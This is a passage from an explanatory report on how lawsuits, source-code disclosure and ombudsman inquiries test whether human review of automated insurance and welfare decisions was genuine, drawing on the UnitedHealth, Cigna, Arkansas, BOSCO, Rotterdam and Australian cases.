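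A party that wants documents must first show that they are relevant to a claim or defence in the case. The judge also weighs their likely value against the cost of producing them. This creates a circular problem for anyone who alleges nominal review, because the best evidence is often in the files they are asking to see. Leaks can provide some evidence without discovery. The original complaint against UnitedHealth cited STAT's report that the company disciplined employees who departed from the software's projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The suit against Cigna followed ProPublica's article.

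A company can also withhold privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. An insurer could withhold a lawyer's memo on whether ten-second reviews are lawful, but not the log of how long the reviews took.

The documents a company hands over in discovery normally go only to the other side, and a judge can issue a protective order restricting who may read confidential ones. The public usually sees a document only if a lawyer uses it at trial or attaches it to a filing that the judge leaves unsealed.

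### One sentence in the plan documents

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The estate and other patients sued in November 2023. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken was hospitalized and that the medical records show the fractures, but denies that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians.

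The patients brought seven claims under state law, including breach of contract, insurance bad faith and unfair competition. They faced two obstacles before they could demand any documents about those claims.

Medicare's appeals process has four levels, which patients must normally finish before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), partly because they alleged that finishing was practically impossible. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end so that none reached a court. Tunheim had to take these allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did either.

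The other obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress has said that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans supersede state law on those plans, with narrow exceptions. In February 2025 Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this basis. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived because of a sentence in UnitedHealthcare's plan documents: "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim wrote that to decide those claims, the court need only examine whether the insurer "complied with its own written documents" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

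This makes the lawsuit an unusually direct test of human review. The patients don't have to prove that Medicare's criteria entitled them to more care, and even a terrible medical decision would not break this promise if clinical staff had really made it. When UnitedHealth asked for clarification, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

The sentence is a weaker promise than it might seem, however. Care coordinators are mostly nurses and therapists, who presumably count as clinical staff. If a coordinator honestly judged that a patient was ready to go home, and a physician signed the denial without reading it, the physician's review would be nominal, but UnitedHealth could still argue that clinical staff had made the decision. That argument would be awkward, because the company has told the court that coordinators cannot deny care and that medical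 directors make every denial. The patients would have a stronger case if they could show that both the coordinator and the physician had deferred to nH Predict, so that neither had made the decision.

Much therefore depends on what it means to "make" a decision, which Tunheim did not have to define. The judge in the Cigna case refused to count a medical director's push of a button as the director's decision. But Cigna's plans reserved the judgement for a medical director, while UnitedHealthcare's wording covers a much larger group of people. A ruling by a trial judge in California also doesn't bind a trial judge in Minnesota.

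### How much UnitedHealth had to open up

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would have covered only whether the company had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" to refuse nursing home care to the patients named in the lawsuit. The company would then have asked for judgment in its favour before the patients could investigate anything else.

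A decent argument for focusing on the few named patients' cases is that, if physicians really did decide them, nobody needs to spend years searching through emails about thousands of others. But UnitedHealth might have answered the question as framed by pointing to the medical directors who had reviewed each named patient's claim. Evidence that their review was nominal could lie in staff targets or in the handling of other patients' cases, which the lawyers might never have reached.

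On 8 September, the court rejected UnitedHealth's bid to split discovery into stages. It found that the split would cause delay and repeated disputes over which stage a request belonged to, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The argument over scope continued anyway, and the patients asked the court to compel UnitedHealth to produce documents it was withholding. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on seven categories of documents in an *Order* (2026) dated 9 March.

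| Subject | What UnitedHealth must provide | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Nursing home procedures since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Policies for two other types of facility, and analyses of compliance with general medical standards |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
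| Money | Records of buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into its use of nH Predict or AI on post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into its other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
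| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Decision-makers | Contact details for staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Contact details for staff on all other patients' cases |

UnitedHealth had objected to providing anything from before July 2019, because it said it did not use nH Predict until then. Elkins wanted the earlier records so that practices before and after the software's introduction could be compared. If staff had to review a patient's coverage when the patient's condition changed under a 2018 manual, but just before the projected discharge date under a 2020 manual, that would be good evidence that the software had taken over part of the decision.

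Elkins noted from a Senate report that denials rose after 2019, but this is weaker evidence of the same thing. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and its software at the same time, so stricter human reviewers could also have contributed to the rise, as could the pandemic, which soon changed who went into nursing homes.

The documents on the software's purpose could show how its designers expected people to use its output. A plan to cut the time physicians spent on each case would support the patients' case, while instructions to treat the number as a rough guide would support UnitedHealth's. Neither would settle how staff used the tool, because people might follow a planning aid without question or ignore software built to replace them.

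Savings projections are also weak evidence on their own, because an insurer might expect careful reviewers to save money if it believed that nursing homes had been keeping patients too long. A forecast would be more incriminating if it assumed that stays would fall to the lengths nH Predict projected, because the company would then have counted on a result before anyone read the files. Elkins saw no such link between UnitedHealth's total profits and the broken promise, so the company could withhold those figures.

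Staff evaluation and discipline records probably matter most for showing whether reviewers were free to disagree. STAT's evidence that people could lose their jobs for missing the 1% target came from a few former employees. With records for all the coordinators, the lawyers could count how many missed the target in 2023 and see what happened to them. UnitedHealth had offered records only for medical directors.

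Evaluations of the medical directors could show whether managers rewarded them for speed, denials or agreement with the projection. If the evaluations show no such rewards, they would help UnitedHealth.

UnitedHealth's AI Review Board oversees such tools internally. Its minutes might show whether anyone had measured how often physicians departed from nH Predict. If the board knew that physicians almost never did and asked no questions, the company's assurances about human review would look much weaker. The board could also have approved the software based on its statistical accuracy without asking how reviewers used it. Papers from government inquiries would let the patients' lawyers compare what UnitedHealth told regulators with what it has told the court.

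Elkins considered the source code irrelevant to the contract claims. This makes sense, because if a contract promises that people will decide, letting software decide breaches it, however good the software is. But refusing access to the data and rules makes it harder to estimate how often nH Predict was wrong, and therefore how often an attentive reviewer should have departed from it.

Elkins refused to order records from inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals because of one paragraph of sworn evidence. In it, naviHealth's Allysia Druga declared that the company did not use nH Predict for those services, and the patients offered nothing to contradict her. A company's sworn account can therefore determine what an opponent gets to see before the opponent has questioned the witness.

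### Three hundred cases and the people behind them

UnitedHealth said that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to notify patients that their coverage would end. It had identified only the medical directors who reviewed the named patients' claims and nine people who had trained staff. Elkins decided on contact details for the staff involved in 300 patients' cases.

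The order doesn't specify who chooses the 300 cases or how, and the value of this list depends on both. Randomly chosen cases can represent the rest. Suppose the lawyers also obtained access logs and found that the physician never opened the file in 60 of 300 randomly chosen cases. The share for all patients would then probably be between about 15% and 25%. If either side had picked the cases, the same 60 would show only that such denials happened.

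The contact details help the lawyers find witnesses, but they don't include those logs. Former employees are particularly useful because lawyers can generally interview them informally, without using any of the 120 hours. The lawyers can then use those interviews to decide whom to question under oath.

### What a deposition adds

Druga's declaration shows why written testimony isn't enough. The company's lawyers help to draft a declaration, and it covers only the subjects they choose. Druga's did not explain why staff had run nH Predict reports when they referred requests to medical directors. In a deposition, the patients' lawyers could ask who received the reports, whether the reports appeared on the physician's screen, and how Druga knew what physicians did with them. An answer of "I don't know" would also be useful, because it would show that the company's general assurances were not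 based on Druga's own knowledge.

Lawyers can also use depositions to test claims in a leaked document, such as the message in which a naviHealth supervisor suggested that a physician wasn't reading everything. The supervisor would have to say under oath whether the remark was based on an access log or a rumour, and the lawyers could then question the physician about the same cases.

A medical director who is asked about a patient from 2022 will probably not remember the case and will likely answer, "I always read the file." US courts allow testimony about a routine as evidence of what happened on one occasion, but the director may sincerely believe this answer and be wrong. An access log with no entries for half of the director's cases would contradict the claim. If the log instead shows that the director had this patient's file open for 12 minutes, testimony that colleagues rushed their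 reviews would do little to help the patient.

In the debt collection case *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, the court could reach a conclusion about one complaint because it had both the computer record for that file and evidence of the lawyer's usual practice.

### Delay, deaths and a new defence

UnitedHealth missed the March order's 21-day deadline, citing the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, and the court gave it until 29 April, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The patients agreed to the delay in return for more time for their own experts.

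Time matters more than usual in a lawsuit by people who needed nursing care, because they may die before it ends. William Hull, one of the named patients, died on 13 February 2026, two days after the court heard arguments over the withheld documents, according to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Substitute Parties* (2026). Hull, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry were themselves plaintiffs in February 2025, but by September 2026 their estates had replaced them. The estates can pursue contract claims, but they can't testify about whether anyone from naviHealth called or what a coordinator said at the bedside.

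At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The doctrine generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It became relevant because of how the patients want to calculate damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), they say that members paid premiums partly for the claims review they were promised, and that a plan that used nH Predict instead was worth less.

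The patients had sought UnitedHealth's Medicare bids to work out that difference. They argued that the new defence came too late and would require further discovery about what UnitedHealth had disclosed to state and federal agencies. They cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine didn't protect a company that had not told the agency about the disputed practice. If the court takes the same view, the dispute over premiums could depend on how UnitedHealth described its review process to the government.

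The defence, though allowed, may still fail. Elkins also moved the deadline for the patients' expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the other dates. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set those dates in May. The patients were to seek approval for a class action by 31 December 2026, fact discovery was to end in March 2027, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027.

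### Two million pages from Cigna

The Cigna case has followed a similar path. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their own plans that entitled them to the tests (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The court let only the patients whose insurance claims had gone through PxDx pursue the two remaining claims. One is that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, by letting PxDx do a medical director's job. The other is under California's unfair competition law.

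The judge gave the patients 21 days to amend their complaint, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna was still answering the same version in May, so the case went ahead without the claim for benefits. As in Minnesota, the dispute is now about who made the decisions, not whether the insurer owed the money.

Discovery has gone much further than most public accounts of PxDx suggest. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by 24 August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed.

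The two sides in the Cigna case agreed on whose files to search, which search terms to use and a protocol for technology-assisted review, in which lawyers typically mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant and software uses those choices to rank the rest. This process can miss important documents, particularly if employees used a nickname that nobody thought to search for. Lawyers can check for this by reading a random sample of the documents the software left out. The number of pages is little evidence of whether Cigna's doctors looked at claims, and one spreadsheet with the start and end time of each batch could be more useful than all the emails.

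The same search is used in *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, another proposed class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. In March 2026 the parties agreed that each Cigna witness would testify only once for both cases. This saves time and prevents witnesses from giving two different accounts, but it also gives the patients' lawyers only one chance to question each witness.

Some of these witnesses speak for Cigna. The patients' lawyers list the topics for these depositions in advance (23 in the California case), and Cigna has to prepare someone to testify to what the company knows about each. Unlike an ordinary witness, who can truthfully say that another department handled something, this representative is supposed to have found out about it. If the topics cover timing, the lawyers could ask where the 1.2-second figure came from and what Cigna believes is the correct figure, which Cigna's lawyers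 had said discovery would show.

Cigna chose two representatives to testify in both cases, and the first did so on 21 April. By late August, individual Cigna witnesses and one of the patients had given seven more depositions. The other representative was due to testify from 13 to 15 October.

That date clashed with the existing timetable. *Minute Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, had set 15 October as the deadline for the patients' request to proceed as a class action. Both sides asked the judge to move it to 29 October, with Cigna's response due on 11 January 2027 and the patients' reply on 15 March. These filings may be the first to quote the depositions at length, although Cigna can ask the court to seal passages it considers confidential.

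### Proving a practice across a whole class

In both lawsuits, a few patients want to represent everyone in the same position. A judge will allow this only if the cases have enough in common, and in a claim for damages the shared questions must normally outweigh the individual ones. UnitedHealth Group argues that the claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances".

This test is hard to apply to nominal review. PxDx seems easier to litigate as a class action because, according to the patients, every claim in it was handled the same way. A ruling that batch approval isn't a medical director's decision could therefore apply to all of them. UnitedHealth's process left more room for variation. One physician may have studied the records while another followed the projection, and the same physician may have done both in different cases.

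Suppose UnitedHealth's medical directors left 40% of 10,000 files unread, but no log shows which ones. A civil claimant normally has to prove that their claim is more likely true than not. On these figures alone, no patient could prove that their own file went unread, even though the insurer would have broken its promise to 4,000 people. If the share were 60%, every patient could say that their file probably went unread, including the 4,000 whose files a physician had read. Courts are wary of deciding individual cases on a bare percentage, so lawyers need evidence tied to each file or a legal theory that doesn't require it.

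The patients' argument about premiums is a theory of that kind. If every member paid for a review process that UnitedHealth didn't provide, it matters less which members' files went unread. But the patients would still have to show that the process was generally missing, and put a price on it. A plan with 100 careless reviews among a million careful ones would probably be worth almost as much as a plan with no careless reviews.

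### Who has to prove that a human decided

The UnitedHealth patients have to prove that the company broke its promise, and they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Missing records therefore tend to help the insurer. If a company routinely deletes its access logs after two years and a patient sues in the third, the patient would have to reconstruct what happened from emails and testimony. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company, but only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

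The GDPR requires an organisation to follow the regulation's principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. A missing log is therefore a problem for an organisation that claims a person took a meaningful part in an automated decision. Records of what reviewers examined and changed would be far more persuasive than a policy that says reviews take place.

In the US, patients have to find proof that human review was nominal, but they have powerful tools for searching the company's files. Claimants in most European countries generally have much narrower rights to an opponent's documents, but they may be able to make progress by showing that software played a central part in a significant decision and then challenging the company to explain what the human did.

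### Allegations, settlements and sealed evidence

Many documents in a lawsuit look official but don't establish what happened. A complaint contains the plaintiff's allegations, and an answer contains the defendant's admissions and denials.

Reports often blur these differences. In September 2026, social media posts said UnitedHealth's AI had a "90% error rate". Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, pointed out in an article that the figure came from the complaint and referred to the share of challenged denials that patients had succeeded in reversing. But the same article states as fact that an algorithm "determined" that Lokken's rehabilitation was over, which the court has yet to decide. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

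Denials deserve the same caution. In February 2025 Tunheim recorded that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in one of its briefs. A year later the company was telling the court that it had used the software since July 2019, but not to make coverage decisions. In the footnote, UnitedHealth may have meant only to deny using it for coverage decisions. Discovery forces a company to specify which use it denies and for which years.

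Many lawsuits end without a finding. A company facing a large class action may prefer to pay before a trial makes its internal messages public, and patients who need the money may reasonably accept. Settlements commonly state that the company admits no wrongdoing. By then, the lawyers might know from logs and depositions how long reviewers spent on each case, but a protective order could prevent them from disclosing it. Journalists can ask a court to unseal documents the parties have filed, but they generally can't get the millions of pages that lawyers may exchange without filing this way.

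## Source code and system rules

If a person has to decide each case, the software must stop and wait for that decision. Source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, can show whether it does. A witness may have forgotten a case and staff may skip a step described in a manual, but a program with no instruction to wait will process cases without stopping for a person's decision.

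Configuration files hold settings that managers can change without rewriting the program, such as a threshold for sending requests to reviewers. Specifications describe what programmers were asked to build. If the system learned from past cases, a model file holds what it learned. Rules outside the software, such as a ministerial order, may also determine what staff can do with its output. So the patients suing UnitedHealth may learn a good deal about the human role without nH Predict's source code, which the court refused them.

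### Whether the program waits for a person

Suppose a welfare agency can stop payments to people who miss an appointment. In simplified form, its program might follow either of these designs:

```
PROGRAM A
on a missed appointment:
    cancel the payment
    send the cancellation letter

PROGRAM B
on a missed appointment:
    put the case in a reviewer's queue
    keep paying

on a reviewer's decision:
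    if the reason is blank:
        return the case to the queue
    else if the decision is "cancel":
        cancel the payment
        send the letter, with the reason
    else:
        close the case and keep paying
```

In Program A, an employee may record the missed appointment, but nobody decides what should happen as a result. Australia's automatic cancellations had the same problem. Program B cannot cancel a payment until a reviewer has submitted a decision and a reason.

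One more instruction would undo much of that protection:

```
if a case has waited 14 days:
    cancel the payment
```

Program B would still have a queue, a review screen and staff with the power to keep someone's payments going. But if 1,000 cases arrived each week and the staff could decide only 200, the program would cancel payments in the other 800 without anyone looking at them. A visitor to the office might see only careful work. If the program instead closed old cases and kept paying, the same backlog would help claimants. Investigators therefore need to find out what the program does when nobody acts on a case. The time limit may be in a configuration file rather than in the code.

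The code for the review screen shows which fields it displays. If the screen receives only a name, a case number and a recommendation, a reviewer could not have seen the person's medical history there, although they might have opened it in another system. Access settings show who can change a result. A system might let any caseworker accept a recommendation but require a supervisor's login to reject one.

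Source code can also show how a name gets onto a decision. In the debt collection case *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, the system added the lawyer's signature after he typed two characters. Another system might add a medical director's name to every denial in an overnight batch, without a keystroke. A reader couldn't tell from the resulting documents which method was used, but could find out from the code.

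A large program may have several routes to the same decision. Ordinary cases might go through the review screen while a separate overnight job handles renewals without it. An investigator who reads only the code for the screen would miss the second route, so it is safer to trace backwards from the instruction that issues the decision to everything that can trigger it.

### Arkansas takes the decision away from nurses

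In Arkansas, Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people wash and dress at home. Until 2016, nurses at the state's Department of Human Services had discretion over how many hours of care each person received. In January 2016 the department merged two programmes into one called ARChoices and started calculating the hours. According to its *Court ordered information*, the department had used a standard assessment since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. It now combined the assessment with a method called Resource Utilization Groups to determine the amount of care as well.

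The algorithm grouped people by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours of home care a week. Those who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to help them breathe, could get more. The two earlier programmes had allowed up to 48 and 56 hours. Someone who had been receiving 56 hours and did not meet those criteria would lose more than 16 hours a week, even if a nurse who knew them well thought they needed all 56.

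Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, equivalent to a drop from 56 hours to about 32. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), Justia's summary of the case, reports that the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. The plaintiffs had profound physical disabilities and sued over their losses, so their average is a poor guide to what happened to the programme's roughly 8,800 other recipients.

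Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* describes 16 pages of rules, which an outside software company implemented for the department. In the lawsuit, Craig Cloud, the director of the division responsible, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could. According to Legal Aid, which represented the plaintiffs, nurses did not know how it worked either.

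This testimony is better evidence about human review than the 16 pages are. An official who cannot explain why someone was placed in a group will struggle to tell whether the placement is wrong, so even a formal power to correct it would have been hard to use. Whoever recorded a person's answers could still have influenced the result, as caseworkers did in Poland, but they would have been guessing which answers mattered.

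The department had a reason to remove the nurses' discretion, since federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. Two nurses might well give different hours to people with the same needs, while a formula at least gives the same hours for the same answers. But the department's public notice of the new rules did not mention the change in how it would allocate hours, and a letter told participants that they would keep receiving "the same services", as Judge Griffen found in a ruling reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

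Griffen ruled against the department because it had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The ruling did not depend on whether a computer should set care hours. The department then said that it could not enrol people or carry out regular assessments without the algorithm. This objection was at least partly legal, because officials argued that the federal approval required the algorithm. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, argued that nurses could go back to deciding the hours as they had before 2016. The department's statement is therefore not strong evidence that nurses were unable to set the hours, since they may only have lacked the authority.

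Griffen later held the department in contempt and ordered it to publish statistics as a punishment. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. People apply to their electricity supplier, which checks their eligibility with a government program called BOSCO. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, describes the process, most of which comes from a ministerial order:

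1. The supplier checks that the paperwork is complete and consistent, and asks for anything missing.
2. Within five working days of receiving a complete application, it enters the household's details in BOSCO.
3. BOSCO checks them automatically against the eligibility rules.
4. Within another five working days, the supplier sees a field stating that the customer does or does not meet the requirements.
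5. The supplier passes the result on to the customer, and must follow it.

A supplier's employee may therefore handle every application without judging whether anyone qualifies. BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal. It also hides some of the applicant's data from the supplier, with good reason, since an electricity company doesn't need to know that a customer is disabled or has been a victim of gender-based violence. But the employee cannot check or change BOSCO's decision.

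Readers can see all this in the ministerial order without the source code. Yet a judge held in 2021 that an administrative body made the decision and that BOSCO was only a tool it used at one stage of the procedure. The government's lawyers made the same argument. The Tribunal Supremo agreed that the program was not an administrative act, but found that its output determined who got the discount. It also noted that Spain's data protection authority had classified BOSCO in November 2024 as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR and rejected the idea that it was merely a lookup tool.

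The order also covers cases where BOSCO cannot complete its check. In the version the Supreme Court quoted, the supplier must then reject the application and tell the customer why. The judge in 2021 had described a gentler process, in which the applicant would be asked for documents that would determine the outcome. The order may have changed in the meantime, or both descriptions may be partly right if people can apply again with more documents. For someone whose income is missing from the government's databases, the difference could determine whether they ever get the discount.

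### What the specifications left unanswered

In September 2018, Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom that campaigns for government transparency, asked for BOSCO's source code, technical specification and test results. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and test cases, which list types of applicant and the result each should produce.

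That year Civio revealed errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio told the court that the program wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio found these problems without the source code, which it wanted partly to check for others.

The judge in 2021 thought the two documents were enough to check that the system worked. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed, holding that a functional explanation could not show exactly how the program worked or whether its instructions followed the law. For example, a specification might correctly say that every pensioner below an income limit qualifies, but a programmer might write an instruction that recognises only retirement pensions. If none of the test cases includes a widow's pension, the program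 passes every test and then refuses each widow who applies.

A caseworker might make that mistake a few dozen times before a colleague noticed, but BOSCO would repeat it for everyone in the same position. Because BOSCO gives no reasons, each person would find it hard to see what had gone wrong or write a useful complaint. The court gave this as one reason for opening the code.

The code was less important to the question of human review, though, because the order already established that suppliers had to follow the result. Checking whether the result followed the law was impossible without the code.

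### Objections to releasing code

Spain's government relied on two expert reports to argue that releasing the code would be dangerous. In one, a senior IT official warned that attackers could study it for undiscovered flaws. Security staff would not be looking for such an attack, so the intruders would have time to read or alter applicants' records, try to reach other databases or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, stated that releasing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The Audiencia Nacional, Spain's National Court, accepted these arguments in April 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) called the decision another setback for transparency.

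The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the factual finding that disclosure carried risks, but it pointed out that the Centre's warning applied to every program. If a general risk were enough, no public body would ever have to release code. The lower courts had failed to weigh the danger against the public's interest in checking a program that decides who gets help with their bills.

The court added that public bodies can prepare for disclosure by building more secure software, and that outsiders may find flaws its developers missed. It cited Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the Spanish government published, as an example. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data.

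The security argument is stronger for some parts of a program than for others. Code that connects to the tax agency's database might help an intruder, but a line that compares someone's income with a legal limit is unlikely to. Civio had asked for just the decision-making part if it couldn't have the whole program. Releasing only that part would often be a sensible compromise, provided it also covered what happens when the program can't reach a result.

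DWP's worry about fraudsters gaming its systems carries little weight for a program like BOSCO, whose eligibility rules are already public law.

Copyright was the other main obstacle. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) argued that copyright did not cover work by public administrations. By the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, Civio had conceded that copyright applied to BOSCO, but it still won. The judges reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, which matters much less when a government writes a program to carry out its own legal duties.

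They suggested that the government could protect its rights by attaching conditions, such as a ban on republishing the code or a duty to keep it confidential. Such conditions would make independent checking harder. If Civio reported that one line wrongly excluded widows but could not show anyone the line, other programmers could not check the claim.

The court's reasoning on copyright would be harder to apply to a commercial product like the software in Arkansas, because a private company may depend on selling it. The regional government of Galicia made a similar argument in September 2026, when it refused to share the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. It said it would lose its return on investment. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the region's transparency commission also opposed disclosure,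 and that the objections included unspecified security problems. Civio has appealed to the regional high court.

### What Spain has released

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025, almost exactly seven years after the original request. Civio said the government had still not delivered the code by the end of that year, and made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. In August 2026, Civio's public collection of documents from the case included the functional analysis and the test cases, but no source code. The government may have delivered the code by then under a confidentiality condition that kept Civio from publishing it.

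In 2018 Civio asked for the version of the program "currently in production". If the government hands over the version in use when it finally complies, the government may already have corrected the instructions that led the program to refuse widows years earlier. Someone refused in 2018 would need the code from 2018, along with the configuration files and any reference data the program used then.

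### Reading a model that learned its own rules

BOSCO applies rules that legislators and officials wrote, so a programmer can compare each instruction with the law. A machine-learning model doesn't follow written rules of this kind. It may combine hundreds of facts about a person through thousands of small calculations, none of which has an obvious meaning. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners obtained such a model, which the city of Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud.

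Anyone with a working model file can run it on invented people. Suppose a single mother of 30 gets a risk score of 0.62, and the score falls to 0.48 when the investigator changes only the number of children. Having children raised her score, but it might lower the score of a man of 55, so the investigator has to repeat the test on many profiles. Some profiles may describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years on benefits. The investigator needs real data, or at least good statistics about claimants, to tell which results matter.

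The score also means little without the threshold. If a city investigates the 1,000 highest-scoring people out of 30,000, a score of 0.62 might or might not be high enough to trigger an investigation. The threshold could be in a configuration file or a manager's email.

Even a complete reconstruction of a model only shows how it produces a score. It can't show whether the staff who received Rotterdam's scores saw them or only a list of names, what they knew about how the model worked, or whether they could drop a case that looked harmless. Reporters have to get that from manuals, interviews and case files. A biased model therefore doesn't prove that human review was nominal. The staff may have examined every case properly, though the people the model picked out would still have faced more investigations than others.

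### When the code and the practice differ

An organisation may release code that differs from the version it used, such as a draft or a copy that lacks a module a contractor maintains. Investigators can test this by running old cases through the code. If they have the original data for 200 applications and the program reproduces all 200 results, they probably have the right version, at least for cases like those. If it reproduces only 170, either the code or the data must be different, and investigators can start by examining the 30 mismatches. An organisation that keeps dated copies of its software can also show which version was running on a given day.

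Code that requires a human decision shows only that a person had to do something. Program B rejects a blank reason, but it would accept a full stop, or the same sentence pasted into 500 cases. Reviewers may also have the power to override the software but hardly ever use it, as in Poland.

The code can at least show which records to ask for. If the program logs each time someone opens a file, the organisation can't credibly say that it never collected that information, although it may since have deleted it. An investigator who knows the name of the table that stores overrides can also ask for that table rather than for "data on human oversight".

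Code is strongest as evidence when it shows that no human step existed. If Program A ran every cancellation, investigators don't need to calculate how long reviewers spent or ask what they were thinking. They still have to rule out a human step outside the program. For example, the agency might say that an official checked the list of missed appointments before uploading it. Records showing that another computer created the list at 2:00 a.m. and uploaded it at 2:01 would refute that claim.

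## Ombudsmen and legislative inquiries with power to demand records

Source code can show that a program never waited for a person, but it can't show why or what the staff thought they were doing, so official investigators can help by questioning the staff. Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies, and many can also open an investigation without one. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can require national government agencies to produce documents and answer questions. Parliamentary committees and commissions of inquiry often have similar powers, and some can use them on private companies.

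Ombudsmen and legislative inquiries can demand records without waiting for a leak, and they can look beyond the few named people whose cases the patients' lawyers in a lawsuit might be limited to. They can also compare what an agency does with what the law requires. In August 2025, that comparison showed that Australian officials had taken part in benefit cancellations for more than two years without making the decision the law assigned to them.

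### "Must" becomes "may"

Many unemployed Australians have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks in return for their benefits. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, while another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties.

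Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews the person. If the official thinks the person can meet their requirements, the person enters the "Penalty Zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

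Before cancelling a payment, a Services Australia official considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the payment to stop if there was no excuse. Parliament then changed the word "must" to "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no good excuse for missing the appointment, but taking away four weeks' income would achieve very little.

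The software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a cancellation continued to work:

1. The official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
2. If not, the official recorded the failure in the system.
3. The system immediately cancelled the payment.

The new decision should have come between the second and third steps. The software did not provide for it, and officials did not make it on their own initiative. The Ombudsman concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. The cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, when DEWR paused them. After that, the system automatically cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a separate rule on failing to reconnect with employment services.

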